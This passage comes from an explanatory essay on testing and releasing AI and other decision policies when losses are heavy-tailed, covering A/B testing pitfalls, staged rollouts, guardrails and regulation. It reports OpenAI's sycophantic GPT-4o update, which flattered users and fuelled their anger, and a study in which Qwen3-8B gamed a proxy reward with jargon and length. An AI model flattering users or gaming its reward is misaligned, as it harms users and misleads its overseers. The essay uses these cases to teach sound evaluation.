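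A limit on CVaR still needs enough data to see the worst cases. A test of policy B on 1,000 cases would include no £5,000 loss 37% of the time, and its estimated CVaR would then be zero. A decision-maker can guard against this by assuming that the worst losses exist but have not yet appeared. If 3,000 test cases contain no loss above £100, the true rate of larger losses could still be one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If no loss can exceed £5,000, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases is then at most

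0.1 × £5,000 + 0.9 × £100 = £590.

A policy with a CVaR limit of £600 would pass. If losses have no known maximum, clean cases can't give a bound without some assumption about the tail, however many cases there are.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a full pass-or-fail procedure for AI agents that work alongside human reviewers. The organisation uses one set of test cases to define success and set a policy for which cases go to a reviewer. It then freezes the policy and runs it on new cases. The policy passes only if the lower confidence bound on its success rate reaches the target. With a target of 76% and 400 new cases, for example, an agent needs to succeed in about 80% of them. If the policy fails, the organisation may change it, but must find new cases for the next test.

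In a trial on 750 medical-record audits, GPT-5.4 alone was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 alone 72.5%. To reach the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. The policy sent cases to reviewers according to the agent's stated confidence, so an agent whose confidence better predicts its mistakes needs less review.

The basic procedure counts every failure equally, so Chatrath and colleagues add an optional limit on CVaR or on the probability of a specified severe event. A decision-maker who suspects a heavy tail should include this limit.

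### Striking results are usually mistakes

The next step is a live experiment. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares the results. This shows reactions that old records can't, but the measurements can still be misleading.

Twyman's law holds that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, apply it to a published test of two web pages. Three of 82 visitors to the old page took the desired action, compared with 12 of 75 visitors to the new one, a 337% increase in the rate. The p-value was 0.009, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear in less than 1% of tests if the two pages were equally good.

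They nevertheless put the chance that the result was a false positive at 63%. They had never seen a comparable improvement in tens of thousands of tests at large companies, and they calculated that a test this small had only a 3% chance of detecting an effect of realistic size. Suppose a third of ideas work, which is optimistic. Of 1,000 such tests, about 670 are of useless ideas, and 2.5% of these, or 17, show a significant improvement by chance. Only about ten of the 330 tests of good ideas show one. Of the 27 apparent successes, 17 are therefore false, or 63%.

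The equation M = G + ξ explains the law, where the metric M is the measured effect, the goal G is the true effect, and the gap ξ contains both random noise and faults in the experiment. An extreme measurement usually comes from whichever of G and ξ has the heavier tail. In Kohavi's *Seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters*, the true effects of changes to Microsoft's search engine Bing on visits per user follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25%. A true improvement of 2% would be eight standard deviations from the mean, with odds of about one in 10¹⁵. Software faults are far more common, so a measured improvement of 2% is almost certainly a mistake.

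The law has exceptions. In the book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi describes a "revenue too high" alert at Bing that turned out to reflect a real gain of 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States. The company repeated the experiment several times before it was convinced. A striking result is a reason to check the data and run the test again.

### A fault that raised revenue

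Another Bing experiment produced accurate but misleading figures. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues report in their 2012 paper *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that a fault caused Bing to show some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. The company judged its progress by both measures.

The users had to search again because the first results were useless, and they clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements were more helpful by comparison. If Bing had selected changes by these two metrics, it would have had a reason to make its results worse.

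Queries per user equals visits per user multiplied by queries per visit. Bad results raise queries per visit at once, but people take time to give up on a search engine, so a short experiment may show little or no fall in visits. Because satisfied users come back, Kohavi and colleagues recommend visits per user as the main measure. They would reduce queries per visit only if users still find what they need, because a user who gives up also makes fewer queries.

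They also recommend continually running A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. About 5% of these should show a significant difference at the usual threshold, and a much higher rate indicates a fault in the testing system. But an A/A test would not have revealed the problem with Bing's metrics, which correctly measured something the company did not ultimately want.

### When rare successes are real

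Twyman's law assumes that errors have a heavier tail than true effects. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies the opposite case, in which most of the benefit comes from a few ideas with enormous true effects. A few large, precise tests are best if the tail of true effects is not too heavy. If it is very heavy, a company does better with many small tests, since even a small test can detect an enormous success.

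A rough calculation shows where the boundary lies. Suppose a company divides a fixed number of users among k ideas. The smallest effect that each test can detect grows in proportion to √k. With a tail exponent of a, the chance that an idea exceeds that level is proportional to k^(−a/2), and the gain from an idea that does so is proportional to √k. The total expected gain from all k ideas is therefore proportional to

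k × k^(−a/2) × k^(1/2) = k^((3 − a)/2).

This gain rises with the number of tests if a is below 3 and falls if a is above 3. Running a hundred times as many tests multiplies the gain by ten if a = 2 and divides it by a hundred if a = 5. The calculation assumes that the company has enough equally promising ideas, that it can discard failures without loss, and that the tests are too small to detect ordinary improvements.

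*Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) shows that if a company rewards teams for measured effects, they can gain by running many small, imprecise tests and launching whatever did well by chance. The company can correct for this by shrinking each estimate towards the average effect of past ideas. If true effects have variance σ² and the test's random error has variance τ², the corrected estimate keeps a fraction σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the original estimate's distance from that average.

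Part of Amazon's shopping site began to score and launch changes this way in 2024. The number of tests fell by about 15%, their typical random error fell by more than 30%, and launches fell by more than half. Kessler estimates that the value of testing still rose by about 60%. The site changed its launch criteria at the same time, so the scoring rule may not have caused the whole increase. The formula also assumes that true effects are normally distributed. If a few ideas have very large effects, it shrinks their results too much, so a company in that position should repeat the small tests with the most striking results before discounting them.

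Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021) found the usual 5% significance rule far from optimal for launch decisions in Amazon's supply chain, where heavy-tailed data are common. They recommend choosing the rule from past experiments, which is difficult because nobody observes the true effects. Kessler, McQueen and Rokkanen (2025), in *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting*, divide the users in each past test into two groups. They use one group's results to determine whether the change would have launched under the rule, and the other group's results to estimate independently what the launch would have achieved.

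### Heavy-tailed outcomes in a live test

Any test is imprecise when outcomes vary enormously between users. At the online marketplace eBay, customers' spending has a tail exponent between 1 and 2, which implies an infinite variance. Wang and Burke (2019), in *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data*, found that the top 1% of buyers accounted for 28% of spending in one sample. Even with two million customers in each group, a test could reliably detect only effects of 7.5% or more on average spending, and most effects are smaller.

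Adding customers reduces random error less than usual when the tails are heavy. Halving the error takes about eight times as many customers if the tail exponent is 1.5, compared with four times as many if the variance is finite.

eBay therefore capped each customer's spending before it calculated the average. When the analysts capped each group at its own 99th percentile, 79 of 500 A/A simulations showed a significant difference at a threshold that should have produced about 50. The two percentiles differed by chance, sometimes by more than $100. A single cap for both groups brought the number down to 46.

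A cap can hide a new version's rare enormous losses, so a company that caps its main measure should track the largest uncapped losses separately.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to its language model GPT-4o in April 2025 after the update did well in a series of tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

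The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

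Before the launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, and the company decided to launch based on the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model's behaviour clearly went against it. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release.

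The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a great many people could have used the faulty version.

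A larger A/B test with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the update, because users did approve of it and the fault was in the metric. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people while evidence accumulated. The account gives no test figures, so outsiders can't judge how strong the good results were. It describes a bias across many conversations but doesn't show whether the harm had a heavy tail.

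OpenAI changed its release process so that problems with behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, can block a launch even if the A/B results are good and the only evidence of them is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. It also added tests for sycophancy, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional trial phase for some updates, in which volunteers would give direct feedback.

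### How much each stage can reveal

A staged release gives a new policy a small share of cases and increases the share only if each stage goes well. Bing (2013) described starting with a small experiment and then expanding to about 10% of users. Before the first stage, an organisation can run the new policy in the background, where it scores real cases without affecting them.

The table shows four stages for an organisation that is assumed to tolerate a severe failure in one case in 100,000. Each stage's stopping point is the smallest number of failures that would be reached less than 5% of the time at the tolerated rate. The last column gives the chance that this rule stops a policy whose true failure rate is ten times the tolerated rate.

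| Cases in the stage | Failures expected at the tolerated rate | Chance of seeing none | Stop at | Chance of stopping a policy ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 1 failure | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 2 failures | 26% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 4 failures | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | under 0.01% | 16 failures | almost 100% |

A policy that is ten times too dangerous has about a two-thirds chance of passing the first two stages. The early stages help find common faults, but a clean result on 1,000 cases is almost no evidence about a failure that happens once in 100,000.

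Releasing in stages limits the number of failures before somebody acts. If severe failures occurred at ten times the tolerated rate, an immediate release to a million cases would cause about 100 of them. In the third stage, the fourth failure would typically occur after about 40,000 cases, and the organisation could stop there. This works only if failures are detected quickly. If they take longer to appear than the stage takes to run, all ten or so failures in that stage will happen before the organisation can stop, so each stage should last at least as long as the slowest important outcome takes to appear.

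Counting failures ignores their size. When a stage is ten times as large as the one before, it has a 10 in 11 chance of producing the worse of the two stages' worst losses, however heavy the tail is. A rule that stops the release at any record loss would therefore stop almost every release. The size of the record is more informative. If the tail exponent is 1.5, the worst loss typically grows by a factor of 4.6 from one stage to the next. The organisation should set a maximum acceptable loss in advance, based on the range of tail estimates from its audits and on what the people affected could bear.

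### Guardrails and continued audits

A guardrail is a measure that must not get worse while the main metric improves. It should be separate from the metric the policy optimizes. For a benefits office, suitable guardrails would include the share of decisions reversed on appeal, the longest delay in payment and the number of claimants who never reply.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, give a simple example of why the choice matters. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward rose steadily, while the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11% and overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. The responses grew until they reached the length limit, which often cut off the answer at the end.

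A guardrail on the accuracy of completed answers would have missed this, because that accuracy rose from 56% to 66% even though only about 35 of the 320 responses after training contained an answer. Tracking the share of questions answered would have revealed the problem at once. A guardrail should therefore cover every case, including those in which the system produced no usable result.

Using more guardrails also produces more false alarms. If each of 20 independent measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off 64% of the time. Lowering the chance for each measure to 0.25% reduces the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but makes real problems harder to detect. The organisation might reserve sensitive thresholds for the few measures that indicate irreversible harm.

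Guardrails can't detect failures that nobody reports, so audits of the goal must continue after release, covering both the top-scoring cases and a random sample. Each stage needs its own audit of the top scores, because a stage of a million cases includes scores a thousand times rarer than any in a stage of 1,000.

### Stopping rules and reversibility

The organisation should write down its stopping rules before the first stage, when it has no results to defend. The rules should state what it will measure, how often it will check, which result will stop the release and who has the authority to stop it. They should also let that person act on a serious warning from testers even if there is no statistically significant result.

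Repeated checks during an experiment require statistical methods that account for them. If an analyst tests for a difference at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Decisions to expand a release have the same problem, since a policy that has ten chances to pass will sometimes pass by luck.

A confidence sequence avoids this because its bound stays valid however often the analyst checks the results. *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean* (2022) provides one for non-negative, heavy-tailed observations and tests it on importance weights with infinite variance. In another simulation, one large weight after about 100 cases made a standard lower bound drop visibly but did not affect the new one. Analysts can use such a lower bound to decide when to expand a policy. To limit harm, they need an upper bound, which again requires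 either a known maximum loss or an assumption about the tail.

Expanding the policy should require good evidence that it meets its target, but a single severe failure in a small stage may be enough to pause it. Pausing should require less evidence because a mistaken expansion can cause irreversible harm, whereas a mistaken pause usually causes only some delay.

To be able to reverse a new policy, an organisation must keep the old system available, and its staff should practise switching back, because even OpenAI needed about a day to do so. The organisation also needs a record of every case the new policy decided, so that it can find and correct the wrong decisions. After full release, it can detect slow changes by keeping a small random group on the old policy, provided that policy is safe for them.

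Switching back to the old system does not undo harm already done, so early stages should leave out irreversible actions or delay them long enough for the person affected to object. HMRC now allows such a delay before it suspends child benefit.

### What the rules require

Laws and official guidance require some of these steps. The EU AI Act applies to companies and public bodies, and its list of high-risk uses includes decisions about public benefits and credit. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

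The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) covers high-impact AI in federal agencies. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments and assigns each system one of four impact levels, based partly on how long its effects last and how easily they can be reversed.

| Rules | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, and tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance | Monitoring, reports of serious incidents, and human oversight with the ability to stop the system |
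| US memorandum M-25-21, high-impact AI | Tests that reflect expected real-world use, and an impact assessment | Monitoring, human oversight, appeals, and an end to uses that do not comply |
| Canadian directive | A published impact assessment, and tests for unintended bias | Monitoring of outcomes, ways to challenge a decision, and a human final decision at the two highest levels |

None of the three specifically requires an estimate of how large the rarest errors could be, an audit of the highest scores, or enough test cases to find a failure of a given frequency. The European requirement for probabilistic thresholds comes closest, because a provider could set one for the rate of severe failures. But the Act requires only that thresholds be appropriate for the system's purpose, so a provider might set one just for average accuracy.
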